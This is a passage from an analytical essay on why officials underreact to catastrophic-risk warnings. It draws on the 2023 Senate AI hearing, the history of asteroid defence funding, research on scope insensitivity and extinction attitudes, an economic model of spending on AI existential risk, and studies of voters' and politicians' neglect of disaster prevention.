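The exchange shows that people in that room could treat human extinction as a joke without embarrassment. It is weak evidence of what Jean-Pierre believed, because Doocy had phrased the question as a deadpan joke and part of a press secretary's job is to avoid committing the president to anything. Her policy answer was also the same before and after he mentioned extinction, so the laughter is the only sign that she might have discounted the stronger claim.

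Nobody laughed when a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman on 16 May 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* records that the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's own statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was.

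Altman talked about jobs. He expected AI to have a significant impact on them, but was optimistic about the new work that would replace what it took over. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied, without mentioning extinction, that he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong".

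Blumenthal had replaced a strange claim, that humanity's existence was threatened, with a familiar one about losing jobs. The absurdity heuristic would explain that, but so would politeness, or a chairman's wish to get to the subject his voters cared about. He was not complacent about AI in general, since he had just compared it to a bomb in a china shop and had chosen to read Altman's sentence aloud. Altman himself let the milder reading stand until Marcus objected, and he may have had more reason than anyone else in the room to fear sounding ridiculous.

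In opening remarks at a later hearing, published by his office, Senator Richard Blumenthal said, "The future is not science fiction or fantasy." He was evidently willing to take odd-sounding claims about AI seriously. But he added that the future was "here and now", which fits fraud and disinformation better than it fits extinction.

### Asteroids and the giggle factor

Asteroid defence is the best test of whether a warning can be taken seriously after being ridiculed, because governments now fund work that politicians once laughed at. The main insider account is *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) by Clark Chapman, an astronomer who helped to warn of the danger. He describes a "giggle factor" that arose whenever the press covered the subject.

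By 1980 astronomers had counted craters on the Moon, and a team led by Luis and Walter Alvarez had argued that an asteroid some six miles wide killed the dinosaurs. A NASA workshop in 1981 considered the danger of impacts to civilisation, but its report never appeared. Some people suspected that NASA had found the subject too controversial. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work to finish the report.

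Ridicule became a problem when politicians took up the subject. Columnists mocked Vice-President Dan Quayle, already a favourite target of comedians, for expressing concern about impacts in a speech to aerospace engineers. According to Chapman, Quayle was reportedly angry with the staff member who had arranged the speech. Any politician who watched this would have learned that mentioning the subject was dangerous, whatever they thought of the science.

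A committee of the House of Representatives nevertheless directed NASA in September 1990 to study how to find threatening asteroids and how to deflect them. The committee acknowledged that the chances of a large impact were extremely small, but considered it "only prudent" to assess the threat because the consequences would be so large. The planetary scientist David Morrison led the group that produced the Spaceguard report in 1992. The report proposed six telescopes that would find 90 per cent of Earth-crossing asteroids wider than a kilometre within 25 years. They would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run.

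A parallel workshop on deflection at Los Alamos made the ridicule worse. The organisers kept reporters out. Participants included Edward Teller, a champion of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, and some researchers wanted to use anti-missile technology against small asteroids, which burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Critics suspected that weapons scientists were looking for new work after the Cold War, and that astronomers wanted money for telescopes. Their mockery included a reasonable objection, much like the suspicion in 2023 that AI executives were advertising their products.

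NASA did as little as it could, sending Congress brief, diluted reports in 1993 and issuing no press releases. Chapman blames this partly on the giggle factor and the row over Teller, but he also says that Wesley Huntress, the official in charge, saw the search as competing with the basic research he preferred. Chapman does not describe officials disputing the crater counts, so the obstacle at NASA seems to have been embarrassment and competition for money more than disbelief. He advocated the search, and advocates may be too ready to blame ridicule when others rank their cause low. Even he thought many other hazards deserved more urgent attention.

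In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter, leaving black spots the size of the Earth that people could see through small telescopes. Before the last fragment had landed, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the objects most dangerous to Earth. The impacts were close to a first occurrence, but they happened on another planet and hurt nobody.

Its effect on officials was brief. Shoemaker led the new committee too, and his report was again late. NASA passed the report to Congress in August 1995 and recommended against starting the survey because budgets were tight. Congress held no hearings. Public interest had waned, and the Republicans had taken control of the House, so George Brown, the Democrat behind the original request, no longer chaired the science committee.

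Interest revived in March 1998, when astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028. They withdrew the claim a day later. In May, after the first of that year's two Hollywood films about impacts had opened, members of both parties criticised NASA at a House hearing for neglecting the danger. Chapman told them in his testimony, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, that "we can still sleep well at night". NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years. American astronomers were still complaining about giggling in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*. But the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) found that NASA had come close to its goal by 2009.

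In 2005 Congress declared that near-Earth objects posed "a serious and credible threat to humankind". Fifteen years earlier, such language might have ended a career. Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those objects at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft, DART, into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid. Payload's *Congress Examines NASA's Planetary Protection Duty* reports that the collision changed the moon's path. Its orbit, which had taken nearly twelve hours, became about half an hour shorter.

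### What moved Congress

The comet's visible impact on Jupiter only partly explains the search programme. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Landis, Johnson and Fast, dates the programme to the aftermath of the impact, so the impact probably did help, but it did so by drawing attention to a proposal that already existed. The House committee had asked for studies four years before the impact, and Congress let the matter drop a year after it. Morrison gives much of the credit to Brown, whose committee pressed NASA both before and after the impact. In 1998, a false alarm and the publicity around two films had a similar effect, which suggests that Congress was responding to publicity as much as to evidence.

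It also helped that astronomers could estimate the hazard. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told Congress that there were between 900 and 1,300 asteroids of the relevant size, and put each person's risk of death from such an impact at about one in a million a year. In a world of six billion people, that averages around 6,000 deaths a year. Chapman's figure was only in the hundreds, so the estimates were far from exact. But both men could explain how they had reached them, and NASA could report each year what share of the asteroids it had found.

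The search was also cheap, as Sagan and Ostro noted in 1994 when they argued for a better assessment of the danger. The 1992 plan would have cost about $300 million over 25 years. Shoemaker's committee cut this to $60 million over ten years for a survey that would find two-thirds of the threatening objects. If impacts kill an average of 300 people a year, in line with Chapman's lower estimate, and deflection works, finding two-thirds of the danger would let a government prevent 10,000 expected deaths over fifty years. That is $6,000 per death prevented, better value than most public safety programmes, though it excludes the cost of deflection in the unlikely event that it was needed.

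What happened to the two survey goals suggests that cost mattered more than ridicule once the subject had become respectable.

| | Asteroids over 1 km | Objects over 140 m |
|---|---|---|
| Goal set | 1998 | 2005 |
| Deadline | 2008 | 2020 |
| Estimated number | 900 to 1,300 | about 25,000 |
| Equipment | mostly existing telescopes | more sensitive telescopes, including one in space |
| Result | nearly met by 2009 | missed |

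Congress set the harder goal but appropriated no new funds for it, and the administration requested none, according to the National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*. In September 2022, the month of the DART collision, the Biden administration wanted to delay the search, according to Bloomberg Law's *Killer-Asteroid Search Hits Bump as Biden Team Urges NASA Delay*. The space telescope designed for the search was still about two and a half years from launch when the astronomer Amy Mainzer submitted her *Written Testimony* in May 2025. Asteroids were no longer an embarrassing subject by then, but the money still came slowly. Delay was easier to defend because the remaining objects were smaller and the worst part of the risk had gone.

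The asteroid search had to compete with other astronomy for funds, but no industry stood to lose by it, so the case provides no evidence of how much difference organised opposition would have made. Warnings about AI are harder to act on in this respect, because the restrictions they call for could cost some of the world's largest companies a great deal of money. Nobody can count the hazard from AI as astronomers counted asteroids, so officials who no longer dismissed the claim as absurd would still have to decide how probable it was.

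## Scope insensitivity, or weak response to the number of lives at stake

An official who takes a warning seriously still has to decide how much to spend in response, and the number of people who might die should affect that decision. Scope insensitivity is the tendency for the value people place on preventing a harm to rise much less than in proportion to the harm's size. The best-known evidence comes from a survey about waterfowl.

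After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska, Exxon expected the authorities to price the damage by contingent valuation, a method in which economists ask members of the public what they would pay to prevent a harm. The company hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to study whether the method worked. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers at two Atlanta malls what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating birds were dying. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

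Each group had more than 280 people, and the differences between the groups were no larger than chance would produce. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that Exxon put no pressure on the team. The result still suited Exxon, because a method that gives nearly the same price for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 is a poor basis for a damages claim.

### Measuring how strong the effect is

Elasticity is the percentage change in the value people place on preventing a harm for each one per cent change in the harm's size. An elasticity of 1 means that the value rises in proportion to size, and 0 means that size makes no difference. For a large change, elasticity is the logarithm of the ratio between the two valuations divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two sizes. In the bird study, the number of birds rose by a factor of 100 and the average payment by a factor of 1.1, so the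 elasticity was ln 1.1 / ln 100, or about 0.02.

The main objections come from survey economists. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) accepts that surveys can produce this result but blames poor design. The bird questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so a shopper who paid attention to the percentages would have seen little difference between them. A few very large answers also distorted the averages. When Carson used figures that excluded the extremes, payments rose with the share of birds saved, and the increase was statistically significant. He still thought the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

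Some apparent insensitivity is reasonable. If five endangered species share a habitat, people may offer as much to protect two of them as to protect all five, because saving the habitat saves them all. They may also doubt that a very ambitious programme will meet its goals, and so pay less than its size would suggest.

Carson counted more than 30 scope tests on independent samples, although critics of contingent valuation had claimed that hardly anyone outside their own circle had tested for scope properly. He also reanalysed two other experiments that Exxon had sponsored. In one, David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who talked through their answers. In the other, Peter Diamond and colleagues asked about stopping development in either one large American wilderness area or all 57. The table gives the elasticity that each set of figures implies.

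| | Increase in size | Average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, original averages | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
| Birds, Carson's fitted line without extreme answers | 100 times | $48 to $64 | 0.07 |
| Birds, thinking aloud, without the two largest answers | 100 times | $54 to $88 | 0.11 |
| One wilderness area or all 57 | about 10 times | $29 to $79 | 0.44 |

Carson is right that people respond to scope, but a response can be statistically significant and still very weak. An elasticity of 0.44 would make 8 billion deaths seem about 50 times as bad as one million, although there are 8,000 times as many. An elasticity of 0.02 would make them seem only about 20 per cent worse. Answers about wilderness are unlikely to carry over exactly to human lives, but how much worse the larger toll seems depends heavily on the elasticity.

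Economists still disagree about how large a response is adequate. In 1993, a panel advising the US government said that a survey was unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness" to the size of the damage. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) disputed the criteria that Desvousges and two co-authors had proposed for judging adequacy. Whitehead (2024) disagreed with the same three researchers about how to test for responsiveness.

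A household's willingness to pay should not be expected to rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. A shopper who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 to save 200,000, which few could afford. A government dividing a safety budget between programmes does not face this limit on each choice, and it has little reason to value the ten-thousandth life less than the first. The elasticity that researchers have measured among American federal employees is therefore more relevant to officials than results from surveys of shoppers.

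### Why larger numbers might not feel larger

Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade proposed in 1999 that people answer such questions by picturing one typical victim, such as a bird covered in oil. The amount they offer then depends on how the picture makes them feel, and they picture much the same bird whether 2,000 are dying or 200,000.

An insurance experiment that Yudkowsky describes fits this account. Researchers asked business students due to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. The students offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip. Cover for the whole trip includes the flight home, so it cannot be worth less. An attack on a flight is probably easier to picture than an attack at some point on a trip.

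A second explanation is that people perceive large numbers as closer together than they are. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which Americans rated how effective a Covid-19 relief plan would be, from 0 to 100. Payments of $24,000 per person scored 36 points higher than payments of $1,200. A national package of $2 trillion scored only about 10 points higher than one of $100 billion, although the larger amount was 20 times the smaller in both cases. In another experiment, when two programmes differed only in price, people chose the cheaper one 69 per cent of the time if they saw the cost per head and 63 per cent if they saw the national total.

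Compressed perception probably does not explain all of the bird result. If people responded to the logarithm of the number, they would pay about 60 per cent more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, but the shoppers offered only 10 per cent more. Compressed perception does suggest that restating a national figure per person could be a simple remedy. This helped modestly in experiments, but they concerned money rather than deaths.

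Kahneman and Jack Knetsch offered a third explanation in 1992, that people who say they would pay for a public good are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to it. They get that satisfaction whether the contribution saves many birds or few. Carson objects that economists should not rule out any motive, provided that people would really pay. He adds that the theory of "warm glow" giving, which Kahneman and Knetsch borrowed, covered voluntary donations, not taxes. The explanation does not fit officials well, because they spend other people's money. The nearest equivalent would be a minister who sets up a small office to address a large danger and feels that it is being dealt with.

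### Psychic numbing

The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied the same weakness in responses to human deaths. He calls it psychic numbing, and Wiener calls it mass numbing. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked students how many lives a medical programme would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000. In effect, the students treated saving 9,000 lives in the smaller population as worth more than saving 90,000 in the larger one.

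Students who reason like this seem to care about the share of a problem that a programme solves. This is an error if every life counts equally, and a minister could easily make it when choosing between wiping out a disease in one district and making a pandemic slightly less likely. But this reasoning would not make extinction itself seem unimportant, because preventing extinction saves everyone at risk.

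Slovic's other well-known result is less secure. In 2007 he, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein reported that people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry Africans. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and reported in 2023 that they found no such difference. The claim that governments fail to act because officials respond to individual victims and ignore statistics therefore relies on a finding that may not hold even for ordinary donors.

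### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because only the second would end human history.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* tested his guess with 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills 100 per cent. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater. If they chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent, the researchers counted them as finding extinction uniquely bad.

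Other groups of participants answered altered versions of the question. In some versions, the catastrophe killed zebras, or left people alive but sterile. One version reminded participants that humanity could recover from the deaths of 80 per cent of people and have a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. Another asked them to assume that the future, if there was one, would be very long and better than the present in every way.

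| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | UK adults | US adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the lost future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Long and excellent future assumed | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The researchers also surveyed people whose main cause was reducing existential risk. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking without a prompt, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

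These results suggest that participants were sensitive to the number of people now alive who would die, although they are sometimes cited as evidence of scope insensitivity. In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone else adds 1.6 billion. Someone who thinks the first step is the greater loss is therefore judging in line with the death toll. Most participants left out the people who would never be born, and philosophers disagree about whether those people should count morally.

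The reminder is the most informative condition for officials. It added no new evidence, yet it doubled the share of people in both countries who found extinction uniquely bad. Many of them had apparently never thought about the long-term consequences, and so had no settled view on whether they mattered. The version with an excellent future is weaker evidence of error, because it told participants to assume something they had no reason to assume on their own.

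Newer experiments provide more direct evidence of insensitivity. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) split 1,000 Americans into two groups and asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The group that answered this question first gave a median of 20 per cent. The other group first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and then gave a median of 9.5 per cent for extinction.

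Even the lower figure is hard to defend if deaths count equally. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city, so a person who went by expected deaths would set a threshold for extinction 8,000 times lower. The threshold for the city cannot exceed 100 per cent, so that person's threshold for extinction would be at most about 0.01 per cent. At least half the participants gave a threshold hundreds of times higher than that. Some may have doubted that a government could do anything about extinction, which would be a reason to rank it lower whatever its probability.

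Lowering people's thresholds did not change their priorities. When the participants compared extinction directly with healthcare, education and other current problems, those who had thought about the city first gave extinction no more weight than the other participants did. Coleman and colleagues gave another group fifteen minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences. This made no difference to priorities either, though it lowered the median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent. If officials are like these participants, a better briefing on the number of lives at stake might change what they say about extinction without changing their budgets.

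### Multiplying the lives by the probability

Economists' standard way to avoid relying on feelings about large numbers is to use the value of a statistical life, which is the total people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their own risk of dying by one in 10,000, they value a statistical life at $10 million. American agencies use similar figures when they set safety rules.

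In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, the expected loss for each American is $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person. For about 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion. Even this leaves out people in other countries and everyone not yet born.

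The expected loss is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, which no government can do. Jones therefore adds assumptions about how much spending can reduce the risk. In his main case, the danger comes once, ten years from now. Spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of the risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income each year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. He also varies the assumptions one at a time.

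| Assumption changed | Best annual spending, share of national income |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 0.1% | 0 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

Spending falls to zero at a risk of 0.1 per cent because the first dollar is worth spending only if it buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's approximation, it buys about three dollars' worth in the main case. At 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the main-case risk, it buys about 30 cents' worth, so the money is better spent elsewhere.

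The probability of disaster and the effect of spending are the inputs that matter most. Halving the value of a life changes the justified spending as much as halving the risk, but agencies have evidence about what people pay for safety, and Jones considers only values from $5 million to $15 million. Informed estimates of the risk, by contrast, differ by factors of thousands. Jones calls 1 per cent relatively conservative and cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put it at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. These are opinions that can't be checked against past cases. Lowering the estimate from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent is enough to reduce the justified spending from one of the largest items in the national budget to nothing.

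When Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from ranges he thought reasonable, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of national income and was zero in a third of the runs. He drew the risk evenly from 0 to 2 per cent, so only about one run in twenty had a risk below 0.1 per cent. A sceptic who thinks such low risks are far more likely would find that the best level of spending was zero in many more runs of the same model.

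Responding perfectly to scope therefore doesn't improve an official's decision if the probability is arbitrary. The expected loss is $100,000 per person at a probability of 1 per cent and $10 at one in a million, so anyone free to choose the probability can justify almost any budget. The same multiplication applies to the benefits of AI. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks of extinction could be worth taking if AI reduced ordinary mortality, so a policy that delayed the technology might also lead to many deaths.

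Jones compares the value of one person's life with that person's income, so the size of the population does not affect the result. An official could reach the same result by considering only his own death, even if he could not grasp what 8 billion deaths would mean or felt nothing at the thought of them. If he accepted a 1 per cent risk and believed that money would reduce it, but still refused to spend, scope insensitivity would be a poor explanation. An official who refuses to spend more likely doubts one of those claims or has other reasons not to act.

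### Huge stakes at tiny probabilities

People who think that enormous stakes should not decide policy when the probability is tiny can still be fully sensitive to scope. The usual example, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is a stranger who threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you give him your wallet. If you answer that the chance is one in a trillion, he can raise the number of victims. Anyone who decides by multiplying the probability by the number of deaths will eventually hand over the wallet.

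Rejecting expected value has drawbacks too. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features. It recommends giving up a certain good for a minute chance of a large enough prize, it sometimes passes up an enormous gain to avoid a minute increase in risk, or it allows circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Reasonable people can disagree about which to accept, so an official who declines to apply expected value to minute probabilities has not necessarily made a mistake. The alternatives to expected value do not all favour inaction either. Coleman and colleagues note that some give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes.

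A researcher could distinguish scope insensitivity from distrust of tiny probabilities by asking people how much they would pay to prevent a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths, and how much to prevent a 10 per cent chance of a billion. Someone insensitive to scope would pay nearly the same for each, while someone who distrusts tiny probabilities would pay far more to prevent the second and would object to doing so only if the chance were minute. People can also make the opposite error, called probability neglect, and react to a frightening outcome as though its probability did not matter.

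The argument against acting on tiny probabilities does not justify inaction by an official who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 per cent. Governments act on much smaller risks, as Congress did when it backed the asteroid search.

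## Short electoral horizons and the lack of credit for prevention

An official can believe a warning, understand how many people might die and still gain by waiting, because prevention costs money now and the disaster may come long after he has left office. A politician's electoral horizon is the period, usually up to the next election, within which he expects voters to reward or punish him. If he neglects a danger because it lies beyond that horizon, he is responding to an incentive, not misjudging the danger's probability or size. Better reasoning might only make him more confident that someone else will be in charge when the disaster strikes.

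The incentive to neglect prevention may come from voters, if they care little about the future or never notice what officials do to protect it. It may also come from politicians' beliefs about voters, which can be wrong. Politicians may also be impatient themselves and prefer results that arrive while they are in office, whatever voters want. Civil servants are not elected, but their budgets depend on elected politicians.

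### A sea wall and a four-year term

Suppose a storm surge has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a city in any year and would cause $20 billion of damage. A $1 billion sea wall would halve the damage. The chance of at least one surge is 3.9 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴) in a four-year term and 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰) over thirty years. Counting only the first surge and ignoring interest, the wall saves an expected $2.6 billion over thirty years, so the city should build it. But even if the wall were finished on the first day of a mayor's term, it would save an expected $390 million within that term, less than half its cost.

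There is a 96 per cent chance that no surge will come during a mayor's term. If he has built the wall, he will then have a large bill and no visible benefit, and if he hasn't, nobody will notice. Even over two terms, the chance of a surge is only 7.7 per cent. Cutting carbon emissions is harder still, because most of the benefit arrives decades after the cost.

Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Suppose the city could halve the chance of a disaster instead of the damage, as better laboratory safety might do for an escaped virus. The probability of a quiet term would rise from 96.1 to 98.0 per cent. After four quiet years, a voter could hardly tell whether the programme had worked, the city had been lucky or the danger had been imaginary. With floods, people can at least compare a protected town with an unprotected one, but no such comparison exists for a disaster that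 has never happened anywhere.

### How American counties voted

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), the best-known evidence that voters fail to reward prevention, compares federal disaster spending with election results in about 3,000 American counties. Healy and Malhotra counted crop-loss payments and debris removal as relief, and flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning as preparedness. For each presidential election from 1988 to 2004, they added up federal spending in each county over the previous three years. They then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with spending, allowing for the national swing, disaster damage and the county's previous vote. Comparing each county with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between counties, but it doesn't account for everything that changes between elections.

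Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even for projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, for which the president could more easily have claimed credit.

From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more relief, which suggests that politics affected where the money went.

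Healy and Malhotra call voters "myopic" in their title because voters reward spending after a disaster and not before it. The word is slightly misleading. Relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over all three years, so Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters were not especially short-sighted about timing.

Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, while clearing debris or repairing public buildings brought the president's party no detectable benefit. They may therefore prefer a cheque to a public good, rather than relief to prevention. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward a cheque that arrived before the disaster. Prevention of an unprecedented catastrophe would mostly be a public good, so voters would not reward it under either explanation.

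### The estimate that one dollar saves fifteen

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the neglected spending was worth. When preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was 1 per cent higher, disaster damage in the next cycle was 0.105 per cent lower. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was about $49.4 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, a saving of $7.37 per dollar spent in one four-year cycle.

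Flood defences last longer than four years, so the researchers added the savings from later cycles. They assumed an annual interest rate of 4 per cent and an annual loss of 6 per cent in the defences' effectiveness. Each cycle's saving is then worth about a third less than the one before, and the total comes to about $15.

The standard error of the damage estimate implies a 95 per cent range of roughly $3 to $27 for this figure, not counting uncertainty about the interest rate or the method. The figure is also an average, and if governments fund the most urgent projects first, each further dollar will save less than the one before. Even at $3, though, spending more on preparedness would have been a good investment.

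The $15 estimate is based on floods, storms and other frequent disasters, so it should not be cited as though it covered AI or a novel pandemic.

### What voters want when someone asks them

Voters may fail to reward prevention because they do not want it, or because they want it but do not know who provided it. Election results cannot distinguish between these explanations, so later researchers asked people directly.

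Surveys suggest that Americans care about disaster prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The ranking was much the same in 2023, when Covid-19 had become less prominent, although support for spending more had fallen somewhat.

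They also asked respondents whether they would re-elect a hypothetical governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. The governor gained 3.3 times as much support from increasing prevention as from increasing relief, which is nearly the opposite of what happened in the counties.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness, whereas the federal government gave it about 6 per cent in Healy and Malhotra's data. People who had lived through a disaster gave no more to preparedness than others, whether the researchers relied on people's own accounts or on records of damage and injuries in their county. More patient people gave slightly more.

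The result for disaster victims is some evidence against the idea that a first occurrence creates lasting demand for prevention, although these were familiar disasters and a new kind might teach people more. Hurricane Katrina helped pass a $4.1 billion flood-protection measure in California in 2006, after years of expert warnings about the levees there. But concern in New Orleans seems to have faded. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, and by mid-2008 only 2 per cent of voters named flood protection as their top priority. Some of that fall must come from the later poll asking for one priority instead of two.

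Information had more effect than experience. When Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, the average amount allocated to preparedness rose only from about $44 million to about $50 million. *Correcting Myopia* (Weller and Jamieson, 2023) reports two experiments on public health during the Covid-19 pandemic, with more than 3,400 respondents. Information about how well preparedness works increased support for it, even among people who had thought public health programmes ineffective.

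Politicians may not know that this support exists. In 2022 Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that American state legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief than about preparedness. When the researchers told members of the public what their state was spending on relief and preparedness, the average respondent wanted about six times as much for each. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on the study, recommends that legislators use this support to improve their chances of re-election. This will help them only if voters who favour preparedness in a survey also notice spending on it when they vote.

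### Whether the 2009 result survives

Healy and Malhotra's result still holds as a finding about votes. None of these later studies repeats the county analysis and gets a different answer, and Gilens and colleagues treat the weak electoral reward for prevention as something to explain. They argue that voters rarely hear about prevention, whereas relief follows a newsworthy event. Respondents in their experiment knew exactly what the governor had spent, so they were much better informed than real voters.

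Voters do sometimes reward prevention, contrary to Healy and Malhotra's claim that they "seem interested only in the cure". Their own paper includes tentative evidence that publicity matters. In the late 1990s the federal government ran Project Impact, a programme that gave 57 communities grants for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 per cent higher in participating counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that other differences between the counties could explain this. The next administration cancelled the programme on the day in February 2001 when an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

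The survey evidence also has weaknesses, since it is easy to favour prevention when nobody is campaigning against the tax that pays for it. Gilens and colleagues tried to check their results against real votes and found that 82 per cent of state referendums on disaster preparedness passed, compared with 75 per cent of referendums generally. But only 11 referendums were about preparedness, and if one more of those had failed, the rate would have been 73 per cent. Some also followed soon after a disaster, and voters in a referendum decide on preparedness directly, which they do not do in a presidential election.

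A president who funds prevention gets no more reward from voters who never hear about it than from voters who dislike it. If voters already want prevention, he could earn credit by publicising it, but that would be much harder if they opposed it.

### What politicians think voters will punish

Researchers have also tested whether politicians become more short-sighted as an election approaches. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, surveyed more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada between 2020 and 2022. They described a bridge in very poor condition and offered two plans. Emergency repairs would take a few months and last 10 years. A new bridge would take five years to build and last at least 60, but would disrupt traffic during construction.

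In every year of the survey, most politicians chose the new bridge. When the researchers rewrote the question to stress longer commutes and public frustration, support fell by 12 percentage points. Being closer to an election made no detectable difference, even when the researchers compared the same politician's answers in different years.

Beliefs about voters mattered more. When asked whether voters focus on the short or the long term, 48 per cent of the politicians leaned towards the short term and 35 per cent towards the long term. Those who thought voters were short-sighted were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge. The belief may not have caused the choice, since an impatient politician may assume that voters are impatient too.

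The study is some evidence against the idea that elections make all politicians short-sighted, but the result may not apply widely. Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, and the researchers measured the time to the next election in years, so they could have missed an effect in the last few weeks before a vote. The bridge was also visibly failing, so nobody had to take an expert's word for the danger, whereas officials warned of something unprecedented would have to. There is even less evidence on politicians' own impatience. Sheffer and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had directly measured how much individual politicians discount the future in policy choices.

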